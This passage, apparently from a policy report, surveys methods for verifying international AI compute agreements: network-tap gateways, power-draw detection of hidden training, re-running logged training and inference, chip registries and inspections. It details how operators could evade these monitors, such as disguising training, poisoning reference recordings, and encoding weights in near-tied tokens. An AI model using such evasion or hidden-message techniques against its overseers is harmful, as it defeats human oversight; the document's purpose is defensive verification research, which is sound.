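The random numbers that overwrite the headers need the same care, since whoever chose them could hide a message in them. Each side therefore supplies half of the randomness:

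1. The operator's device and the verifier's device each pick a number and hand over a commitment to it.
2. Both reveal their numbers.
3. The gateway combines the numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

If the operator picked 0110 and the verifier 1011, the result is 1101. (The numbers used in practice would be much longer.) Neither side can control the result, because each fixed its own number before seeing the other's. The devices prepare these numbers in advance so that packets don't have to wait, and both sides can use their own copies of the traffic to check that the gateway used the right ones.

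The gateway must also avoid hashing data that are easy to guess. Chatbots often send an answer one token at a time, and a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. If the gateway hashed each token separately in a predictable format, the verifier could work out the answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip as fast as a bitcoin-mining chip could guess up to about seven tokens of ordinary text within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens together, or hashing around 100 packets at a time.

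### What the gateway would cost

For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and that every token travels in its own 200-byte message. This creates 40 gigabytes of traffic a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill about 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 a drive, the operator would pay about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would need 200 petabytes to store the hashes if the gateway hashed each message separately, but only 2 petabytes if it hashed messages in groups of 100. These estimates are deliberately high, since operators could compress the data or put several tokens in one message.

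They estimate that one programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash the traffic as fast as it arrives, using roughly 13% of its circuits. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. The German stock exchange already uses similar equipment, with dozens of network taps that record the exact time of trades.

When Cankaya and colleagues published the gateway design in mid-2026, they had not tested it in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/8,000 of the traffic in the example. They estimate that the largest remaining leak could carry about 40 megabits a second out of a cluster of 200,000 chips in the worst case, and that most of this leak would disappear if a verifier could reproduce the cluster's output exactly. The gateway records only what passes through it, so someone would also have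 to inspect the building for other ways of getting data out, such as a radio link.

### Recognising training from a chip's current

A power sensor collects far less information than a network tap, so an operator may find it easier to accept. But the verifier has to infer the kind of work from the chip's pattern of power use. Training has a distinctive pattern because it takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference for the same amount of text, and because the chip updates the weights after each batch. During the update, the chip mostly waits for its memory, so its current briefly dips.

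In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell training, inference and other work apart. The classifier was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training examples. Accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256, so a verifier could probably use cheaper equipment.

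Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the disguises, but 48 to 88% for the hardest one. Adding a second test that looks for the dip in current raised detection in that case to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69% in the four models for which they list the slowdown.

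*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chip's own counters instead of an outside sensor. Its software read nine values once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. The software was 98.2% accurate on nine types of Nvidia chip, but it caught only 43 to 87% of the hardest disguised training when it had no examples of that disguise. The people who devised the disguises had access to an earlier version of the classifier, as a determined cheat might. The method is cheap because the counters already exist, but it works against the chips' owner only if the owner can't falsify the readings, and preventing that again requires secure hardware inside the chip.

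### Comparing a chip's current with the declared work

A classifier needs examples of forbidden work, so it may miss work that an operator disguises in a new way. Scher and Thiergart proposed that the verifier instead record the electrical pattern of the operator's declared work and later flag anything different. Kimpson (2026) tested this on one H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, apparently the first such experiment with a sensor outside the chip.

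He recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was inference by a small language model (reading prompts and generating answers), plus idle time. He also recorded openly run training, five ways of hiding training, and some non-AI work. His software split the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers, such as the share of the current's variation within a certain frequency range.

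Kimpson fitted a statistical model called an isolation forest only to declared work. The model repeatedly splits the windows at random and gives high scores to those it quickly separates from the rest. He then scored a second set of declared recordings and set the threshold so that 5% of them exceeded it. For continuous monitoring, a new window starts every second, and the software raises an alarm if three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

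In recordings Kimpson used while developing the method, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training hidden in the five ways. On a separate test day, he hid episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored. The median delay was 3 seconds, not counting 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. All 188 episodes were hidden in the same way, by having the chip alternate between training and inference.

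The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all except about 29 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarms during those 29 minutes, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour during inference.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Nine counters on the chip | Current in the power cables | Current in the power cables |
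| Learns from | Training, inference and other work | Training, inference and other work | Declared work only |
| Hardware | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
| Hardest disguise, if new to the software | 43–87% detected | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with a second test | Not tested |

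The last row is a reason not to rank the methods by their main results. Kimpson did not include the kind of disguise that worked best against the two classifiers, and none of his disguises adapted to his detector. He rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on his own recordings. One missed a hidden training run completely, and the other detected it but also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. These errors suggest that a classifier from one laboratory may not work on another operator's chips, though differences in the measuring equipment may explain some of the errors.

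An alarm from Kimpson's check means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI work set it off 99.8% of the time, and so did a training run that discarded every update. With a classifier, the verifier would at least know that the work looked like training. The check therefore suits an agreement that requires operators to declare all their work and treats an alarm as a reason to investigate.

### When the reference recording is wrong

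Kimpson's method depends on reference recordings of declared work, which the verifier makes while the operator controls the chip. Faulty recordings can cause the monitor to raise alarms over declared work, or to miss hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong.

If the recordings leave out a kind of declared work, the monitor usually fails in an obvious way. When Kimpson used only recordings of answers being generated, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. This made the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice the problem immediately.

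The silent failure is more dangerous, and it can happen by accident. Kimpson left idle time out of the part of the reference used to fit the model but kept it in the part used to set the threshold. The model therefore gave idle windows high scores, which raised the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

An operator could cause the same failure deliberately by doing a very small amount of training while the verifier records the reference. Kimpson set his threshold so that the highest-scoring 5% of 340 windows, or 17, lay above it. When he added 18 windows of training, they took up almost all of the top 5%, and the threshold rose into the range of their scores. The monitor then missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work. Training in the other part of the reference also kept the monitor from detecting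 hidden training, because the model learned to treat training as normal.

The verifier can check for silent failures by running some training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. In the accidental case, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, so one trial would have exposed the fault. But after Kimpson added the 18 windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training while missing the hidden run, so the trial has to resemble hidden training. Inspectors should also make the reference recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training. They should record on several days, because a monitor using a reference from a few minutes of one day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

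### How much computation a power reading can hide

Some agreements would limit the amount of computation, whatever its purpose. Every operation uses energy, so metering a chip's energy use puts an upper bound on how much it computed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham show that this bound is weak, because the energy per operation varies so much. On an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format.

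Suppose the operator really does perform the $C$ operations it declares, each of which could cost between $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$. It can perform them as cheaply as possible and spend the difference on hidden work, which costs at least $r_{\text{hidden}}$ per operation. If the energy the chip uses for everything else is uncertain by $\Delta E$, then

$$\text{hidden operations} \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}})\,C+\Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}.$$

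An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If the operator declares 42% of that, honest work could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. Adding another 41 watts of uncertainty to this 143-watt difference gives 184 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that is enough power for about 360 trillion hidden 8-bit operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The chip has time for them because it is free 58% of the time and works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

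That bound is the worst case, in which every uncertainty favours the operator. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41% of capacity. The bound falls to 5.9% if the verifier can impose several restrictions, including re-running the declared work under known conditions. If 5.9% also applied to 100,000 H100-class chips, the operator could still hide about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, five times the EU's threshold for a training run. A power meter would therefore be more useful for recognising the kind of work than for measuring its amount.

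### From one chip to a cluster of 100,000

Kimpson's language model had 168 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than a trillion-weight model. A company with 100,000 chips might also run many different models for customers whose demand changes by the hour, and the reference would have to cover all this work. Kimpson did not test how much recording that would take, or whether a reference from one chip works for another.

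At one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Since a large training run occupies thousands of chips, the verifier could choose to investigate only when many chips trigger alarms at once, but nobody has shown how well this would work with outside sensors on a real cluster. Data from 100,000 probes like Kimpson's would total about 40 gigabytes a second, although the software could reduce this on site to a few numbers per window.

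Training on many chips requires them to exchange data constantly, which may make it easier to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, though they never used more than eight.

A verifier could avoid installing 100,000 probes by measuring the power of the whole site. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their combined power rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham look for this rhythm. It drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, and a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Their software instead cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and searches for the best path through them:

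$$V=\frac{1}{36}\max_{\text{paths}}\Bigl[\sum_j L_j-\lambda\sum_j d_j\Bigr].$$

Here $L_j$ measures how far the chosen frequency stands out in frame $j$, $d_j$ is the size of the jump from the previous frame's frequency, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for jumping. A real rhythm gets a high score even if it drifts slowly, but random fluctuations don't, because following them requires too many jumps.

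With this method, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of periods without a large training run. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only an extreme form of one worked, and it hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the method caught at least 87% of the runs hidden this way. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93 to 267% more computation to get an equally good model while hiding the rhythm this way.

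These results come from simulated data-centre power readings. The simulation also leaves out batteries large enough to smooth the site's power completely and erase the rhythm. Other machinery with a similar cycle could cause false alarms, and the method doesn't cover training in which the chips aren't synchronised.

Power readings are less informative about undeclared sites, where the verifier has no meter. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously. An electricity company would notice a load of that size, but other industrial customers use as much, and an operator that generates its own power would not appear in the company's records.

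## Testing logs by re-running the computation

A hash from a gateway, or from a chip's snapshot of its weights, commits the operator to specific data, but it doesn't show that the declared job produced that data. The verifier can test this by re-running part of the job and checking whether the result matches.

In principle, a verifier could instead ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation is correct and reveals nothing else about it. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about a month.

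### Repeating parts of a training run

To re-run training, the verifier needs a training transcript, which Shavit defines as the run's settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order they were used, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The operator commits to the transcript by giving the verifier its hashes. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats only a few segments, each from one checkpoint to the next.

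The idea comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), in which Jia and colleagues wanted to let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves, for instance in a dispute over ownership. The check was meant to cost less than the training and to work even on different hardware. The verifier:

1. checks that the starting weights look random;
2. chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints;
3. loads the first of each pair and trains on the logged data until she reaches the second;
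4. compares her weights with the logged ones.

If $W$ is the logged checkpoint and $W'$ is her own result, she accepts the segment when

$$\lVert W-W'\rVert<\varepsilon.$$

She needs the tolerance $\varepsilon$ because noise in the hardware makes even two honest runs drift apart.

The amount of computation an inspector needs depends on how small a share of false segments she wants to be able to detect. Suppose a run used 10,000 chips for 90 days and the operator saved a checkpoint every hour, which divides the run into 2,160 segments. If 10% of the segments are false, she needs to re-run 29 of them for a 95% chance of finding a false one. This takes 1.3% of the original computation, or about 12 days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. If only 1% are false, she needs to re-run 300, which takes 14% of the original computation, or about four months on the same cluster. Shavit expects operators to comply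 much more readily with a 1% computing overhead than with a 20% one.

### Forged transcripts

The tolerance is a weakness because several different checkpoints may fall within it, so a false one could pass (*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, 2021). Other researchers soon found ways to forge transcripts that passed the original check. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for blockchains, avoids the tolerance by having verifiers re-run randomly chosen stages of training and compare the hash of the resulting weights with the logged hash. This works only if both machines produce exactly the same numbers.

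A treaty verifier also faces a stronger opponent than Jia and colleagues considered. Their forger had only the finished model and the unordered training data. An operator that breaks an agreement starts with the true transcript and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the training. Shavit calls this problem "proof-of-training-transcript" and leaves it unsolved.

The main fixes come from proof-of-training-data, a 2023 method by Choi and colleagues that Baker and colleagues extend. Each fix is a rule that makes a certain kind of forgery harder.

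| Forgery | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Join segments of different runs together | Test every segment for a sudden jump in the weights |
| Present a half-trained model as a fresh start | Generate the starting weights from a short seed with an agreed random generator |
| Arrange the data so that training leads to weights chosen in advance | Put the data in a verifiably random order |
| List harmless data that the model never saw | Test whether each checkpoint remembers the data listed just before it |
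| Write "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data | Inspect the code |

Random re-runs are not enough to catch the first forgery. If the only false segment among 2,160 is the one where the operator joined two runs, 29 re-runs have a 1.3% chance of including it. Checking every segment with a test that takes little compute is much more likely to find it.

Random ordering is probably the most powerful of these rules, because it defeats every forgery that relies on a carefully chosen order of data. But it doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data during the run, because the data don't exist beforehand to be shuffled. Shavit also suggests that the operator commit to the data before the run starts, which is impossible here for the same reason. This is a serious gap, because developers use such training to improve models at coding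 and other tasks. Baker and colleagues think the verifier might instead check how the model generated the data.

Records that the operator doesn't control can limit forgery further. If a chip or a network tap recorded a hash during the run, the re-run must reproduce the data that was hashed. If all the operator's other computing is accounted for, the operator has little left to make a forgery with. The verifier can also keep some of her tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so the operator must commit to a transcript without knowing what she will look for. Baker and colleagues concede that nobody knows which combination of rules would be enough, and that researchers have tested the rules only in limited experiments.

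### Why the same model gives different answers

For inference, the log contains prompts and answers. The verifier re-runs a sample of the prompts and compares the new answers with the logged ones. This could expose an operator that logs a model that has passed its safety tests while serving customers a different one. But an honest operator's logged answers may not match the new ones exactly either.

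Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip rounds each result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests the chip is handling.

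The differences are tiny, but they can change which token comes next when two candidates are almost tied. The rest of the answer may then change too, because the model continues from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model, with all deliberate randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs.

### Replaying logged answers

Karvonen and colleagues propose a method called Token-DiFR, in which the verifier feeds the logged prompt and answer into her own copy of the model. At each position, the model calculates the token it would have chosen given the logged text up to that point, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. The model can process all the positions at once instead of generating the answer again, typically with three to five times the throughput.

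To write an answer, a model gives every possible token a score, $\ell_i$. A common sampling program then adds a random number, $g_i$, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, $T$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i=\ell_i+T\,g_i.$$

The random numbers come from a seed. If the operator logs the seed, the verifier can reproduce them and calculate how far the logged token falls short of the one her copy prefers:

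$$\delta=z_{\text{preferred}}-z_{\text{logged}}.$$

The gap is zero if the tokens are the same, small if the model scored them almost equally, and large if the model was very unlikely to choose the logged token. She averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory, a wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Over 98% of the tokens from honest set-ups matched. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method distinguished the large faults from honest work almost perfectly after 100 to 500 tokens in the two smaller models. A subtler fault, rounding the model's working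 memory to 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The verifier gets better results if her equipment matches the operator's. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different chips, they could not reliably detect the largest model's temperature change with the standard average. With matching chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

The seed makes the check harder to cheat. A simpler method measures only how likely the model was to write the logged text, and Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a model with rounded weights. Token-DiFR still detected the fault. The researchers also compared compressed samples of the model's internal calculations, which revealed 4-bit weights after two tokens. But this comparison can't show that the model wrote the text, because the operator could write any text, run the declared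 model over it afterwards and log the matching calculations.

A failed replay doesn't prove that the operator cheated. Anthropic once took weeks to notice a fault in its inference service. When Moonshot AI compared other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model with its own, some matched only 61 to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model uses tools.

### Messages hidden in the answers

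Whoever controls the server can exploit even small differences by choosing between nearly tied tokens so that the choices encode a secret message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this as a way to steal a model's weights, but an operator could also use it to get the results of undeclared work past a gateway.

In their design, a server between the model and its users logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, isolated server replays a random sample. For a model with 30 billion weights, they estimate that an undetected attacker could then hide less than 0.5% of the information the answers could otherwise carry. Stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its main text gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times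 lower.

The estimate assumes that the log is complete and that the attacker can't predict which answers the server will replay. It also depends on the amount of traffic. Cankaya and colleagues think 40 megabits a second could leak from a site with 200,000 chips even with the replay check. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take less than three days.

Rare false alarms also add up over many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest answers from four models and found mismatches in 0.40 to 1.75% of the tokens. Between 41 and 87% of the answers contained at least one mismatch. At least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers raised an alarm when a single token classed as dangerous by Rinberg and colleagues' rule was enough to trigger it.

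Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combine the evidence from many answers. Their test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, provided the prompts and equipment stay similar to those used to calibrate it. It raised no false alarms in their simulations, but it misses some attacks. On one model, it never detected an attacker who knew the seed and changed only near-ties.

Removing the noise may be a better solution. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab showed that software can give identical results on the same hardware if it always adds numbers in the same order, regardless of how many requests it is handling. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has since published such software for its V4 model, supposedly with little loss of speed. The verifier could then require an exact match, which would leave no near-ties to exploit. The operator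 would have to log its software versions and settings, and the verifier would need the same type of chip or a program that imitates it.

### How many answers to replay

By the formula for random checks, replaying 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% are false:

$$1-(1-0.001)^{3200}\approx 0.96.$$

The replay takes little compute. If each record contains 1,000 tokens and a chip processes 2,000 tokens a second, it takes the equivalent of 27 minutes on one chip. But if 0.1% of a billion daily answers are false, that is a million false answers a day.

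A single replay may also be inconclusive. A 1,000-token answer may be enough to reveal 4-bit weights, but to detect subtler changes, the verifier would do better to pool evidence from many answers.

### Whether the logged work adds up

Re-running logged jobs can't reveal a job that the operator never logged, so the verifier also has to explain any gap between the logged work and what the chips could have done. The figures below are illustrative. If 10,000 chips of the H100 class work for 30 days at 40% of full speed, they perform

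$$10{,}000\times10^{15}\times(30\times86{,}400)\times0.4\approx1.0\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Suppose the logged jobs add up to only 0.8 × 10²⁵. The missing 0.2 × 10²⁵ is twice the threshold at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run, but the gap may have an innocent explanation.

| Explanation | What happened | Record that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow code | The declared jobs ran at 31% of full speed, not 40% | Time-stamped checkpoints and a timed re-run |
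| Idle or broken chips | About 2,000 chips did nothing | Job scheduler, chip registry and power readings |
| Repeated work | Jobs crashed, and the operator didn't log the hours it had to repeat | Times of crashes and restarts |
| Undeclared work | About 2,000 chips ran another job | Power readings, and traffic that matches no logged job |

A timed re-run is the best way to tell slow code from undeclared work. Suppose the time stamps show that a training segment took 60 minutes in the data centre. The verifier runs it again on the same type of chip and adjusts for having fewer chips. If the re-run takes the equivalent of 60 minutes, the code is slow. If it takes 46, the declared job needed only about 77% of the chips' time, and the operator has to explain the other 14 minutes. Power readings can help, since chips draw less power when waiting than when calculating.

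The comparison is not exact, because 10,000 chips may lose more time exchanging data than 1,000 do. In this example, each percentage point of speed equals about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the verifier would have to know the true speed to within about four points to notice a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP. With 100,000 chips, the margin would shrink to 0.4 points.

An operator could also close the gap on paper by exaggerating its declared work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

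- It declares the same job more often than it ran it. The verifier can look for near-identical entries.
- It declares inference whose answers it can predict without running the whole model. The verifier can demand the model's internal calculations as well as the answers.
- It submits code full of useless calculations that it never performed. Software can search the code for them, but Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three to counter.

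### A cluster that both sides have inspected

No company will give its training data and weights to a rival state for a re-run. Shavit's solution is a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The check would go as follows:

1. The operator hands over the hashes of its transcript.
2. The verifier chooses the segments to repeat.
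3. The operator brings the real data, code and checkpoints into the cluster, where software compares them with the hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the segments and runs any tests that the agreement requires, such as a test of whether the model can help build weapons.
5. The verifier learns only whether the operator passed.

The verifier's program could leak part of the model by hiding it in a long report, so its output must be limited. If the program can report only "pass" or "fail" for each segment, 300 segments can reveal at most 300 bits, which is negligible compared with terabytes of weights. The operator's code could also attack the verifier's program and force it to report a pass. Baker and colleagues therefore want strong security at every level, from the verifier's software down to the chips. This should be easier in the cluster than in the operator's data centre, because both sides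 can guard the cluster and it has far fewer chips to examine.

Choosing the chips is harder because the tests work best on the operator's own type of hardware. Checking a Huawei data centre might therefore require a cluster of Huawei chips that American inspectors are willing to trust. Shavit expects that maintaining such clusters could be quite challenging. He suggests asking the operator to use its own chips to calculate extra information that it could produce only if the transcript were genuine, such as additional checkpoints between two logged ones. A smaller neutral cluster could then check this information. Cankaya and colleagues suggest re-running the computation on hardware that the verifier doesn't trust, with network taps controlling what enters and leaves it.

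Software for replaying inference already exists. Karvonen and colleagues have released theirs for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and have tried it on companies that serve Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Rinberg and colleagues have published their code too. However, none of these tests used a model with more than 32 billion weights, and no method for checking training is yet both efficient and proven hard to fool. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed the trusted cluster among the things still to be built, and Cankaya and colleagues left the replay facility out of their 2026 gateway design.

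## Who holds the records and what happens when they do not match

Someone has to keep the chip registry and the logs, compare them, and decide what to do when they do not match. The proposals assign this work to an international agency, to the United States and China directly, or to national regulators and auditors.

### An international agency under two governments

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues describes the agency in the most detail. Each country would gather its AI chips into sites that it declares to the agreement's technical body. Data centres with more than 10,000 chips could stay in place under private ownership once they have monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move into larger, guarded buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. The 120-day deadline looks too short for small clusters, since the paper's timetable allows two years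 for those of 16 to 100 chips.

Each country sends the technical body a register of its clusters and updates it at least every 90 days. Each country also gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the body has to approve the move.

Article VII requires continuous on-site monitoring of chip use. The technical body may combine inspectors, cameras, sensors, on-chip mechanisms, the operator's declarations and re-runs of declared work. It may also limit the speed of the links between chips, because training needs much faster links than inference. If the body still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, which gives the operator a good reason to help the monitoring succeed.

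For training runs above 10²² FLOP, about what 16 H100s can do in a week, the operator must show the technical body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they may not take data away. But the body passes everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The draft does not guarantee other members the same access.

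Any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the agreement's executive council has to approve it by consensus. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues model the mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it. If the two-member council adopted this rule, an inspection would go ahead unless both members objected.

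After approval, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from another member country may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year.

### Direct checks and national regulators

The United States and China could also check each other without an agency, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. The 1991 START I treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Neither side had to approve each one because the treaty had already granted the right to inspect.

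Direct checking suits the technical designs that reveal the least, such as Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, which gives the other state only hashes, and Shavit's trusted cluster, which gives it only a verdict. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, combines similar elements, with single-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for confidential computations. But in a purely bilateral arrangement, nobody can settle a dispute. If the United States reports missing chips and China blames a clerical error, other countries can only choose which of them to believe.

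National regulators would be the least intrusive choice to hold the records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would check for this notice before providing the chips. When a company such as Google trains on its own chips, no outside cloud company would make that check. Auditors like those Avellar and Grunewald propose for export controls could instead examine the company's raw records and report only a verdict.

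This would work against a company that deceives its own government, but not against a government that cheats, because its regulator could approve the false records. An auditor licensed by the Chinese government would also do little to reassure the US government.

| Arrangement | Who sees raw records | Who sees only hashes or verdicts | Who can order an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agency, as in the draft agreement | Inspectors on site; the technical body, the United States and China see whatever leaves it | Other members, if the body reports to them | The executive council, by consensus |
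| Direct US-China checks | The operator | The other state | Either state, up to an agreed number |
| National regulators and auditors | The regulator or auditor | The international body and other states | The regulator, in its own country |

### Five thousand missing chips

Suppose the registry lists 20,000 H100s at a data centre and inspectors find only 15,000. The gap may have an innocent explanation. The registry could be up to 90 days out of date, and the missing chips may have moved to another declared site. They may be in a warehouse because part of the building isn't ready. Somebody may have entered a delivery of 625 eight-chip servers twice.

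Hardware failures can explain only a small number of missing chips. A site with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year at the American supercomputing centre's annual rate of 0.45%. The operator cannot claim that it scrapped the rest of the missing chips unless inspectors certified their destruction.

The inspectors could follow up in five steps:

1. They stop all movements of chips into or out of the site and list the serial numbers they couldn't find.
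2. They look for duplicate entries and compare the list with transfer notices, repair records and delivery confirmations.
3. They ask the missing chips to answer a location check. If some answer from near another declared site, an inspector goes there to count them.
4. They search storerooms and repair workshops, and switch on a sample of the chips they find in case some are dummies.
5. They read the site's power records. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, 5,000 H100s draw about 5 megawatts, so a drop of that size would show when the chips left. If the power never reached the level for 20,000 chips, the missing ones probably never ran there.

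Inspectors have little time if the limit on training is low. At 40% of full speed, 5,000 H100s perform about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so they would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in six days. Under Article XI, the country has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. The council must then agree to an inspection, and the host has another 24 hours to open the site. If the country used all its time, inspectors would arrive on the sixth day at the earliest, when the forbidden run might be over. They would also need to know which building to visit. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same chips would need about 58 days, and the procedure would probably be fast enough.

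### When refusal counts as evidence

A country that has hidden the chips may refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could presume a violation in that case, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself. The agreement would need to specify when this presumption begins. A late document is weak evidence because honest companies lose paperwork too, but a country has much less excuse for keeping a site closed after the 24-hour deadline.

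How much a refusal reveals depends on how often honest operators refuse. Suppose one in ten such discrepancies hides a violation. Suppose also that 80% of cheats refuse access, but so do 5% of honest operators, because they want to protect their secrets. After a refusal, the probability of a violation is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.05}\approx 64\%.$$

If inspectors let operators cover sensitive equipment, perhaps only 1% of honest operators would still refuse an inspection. There would then be a 90% chance that an operator who refused was violating the agreement, so protecting operators' secrets also helps the inspectors.

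In 1992, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency, which had also received intelligence from member states, demanded a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations, although no inspector had seen inside the sites. But North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop its programme.

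Under the draft agreement, the council can respond to a violation with closer monitoring, sanctions or a demand that the country give up hardware. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. Article XII therefore also lets a member act alone on "credible evidence". As a last resort, that member could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips, and the council would review the action afterwards. Because the penalties are so severe, both sides need to find mistakes such as a duplicated registry entry before anyone acts on them.

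### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

The IAEA's basic method is to compare a country's declared nuclear material with what inspectors find. Scher and colleagues report that it monitors over 700 declared facilities, and cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear-armed countries. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired their weapons without joining it, and North Korea is a former member.

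Iraq was a member, and its accounts of declared material balanced. Before 1991, inspectors visited agreed points in declared facilities and did not search for undeclared ones. After the Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a complex they had regularly visited. The programme did not appear in the accounts because it used material and buildings that Iraq had never declared.

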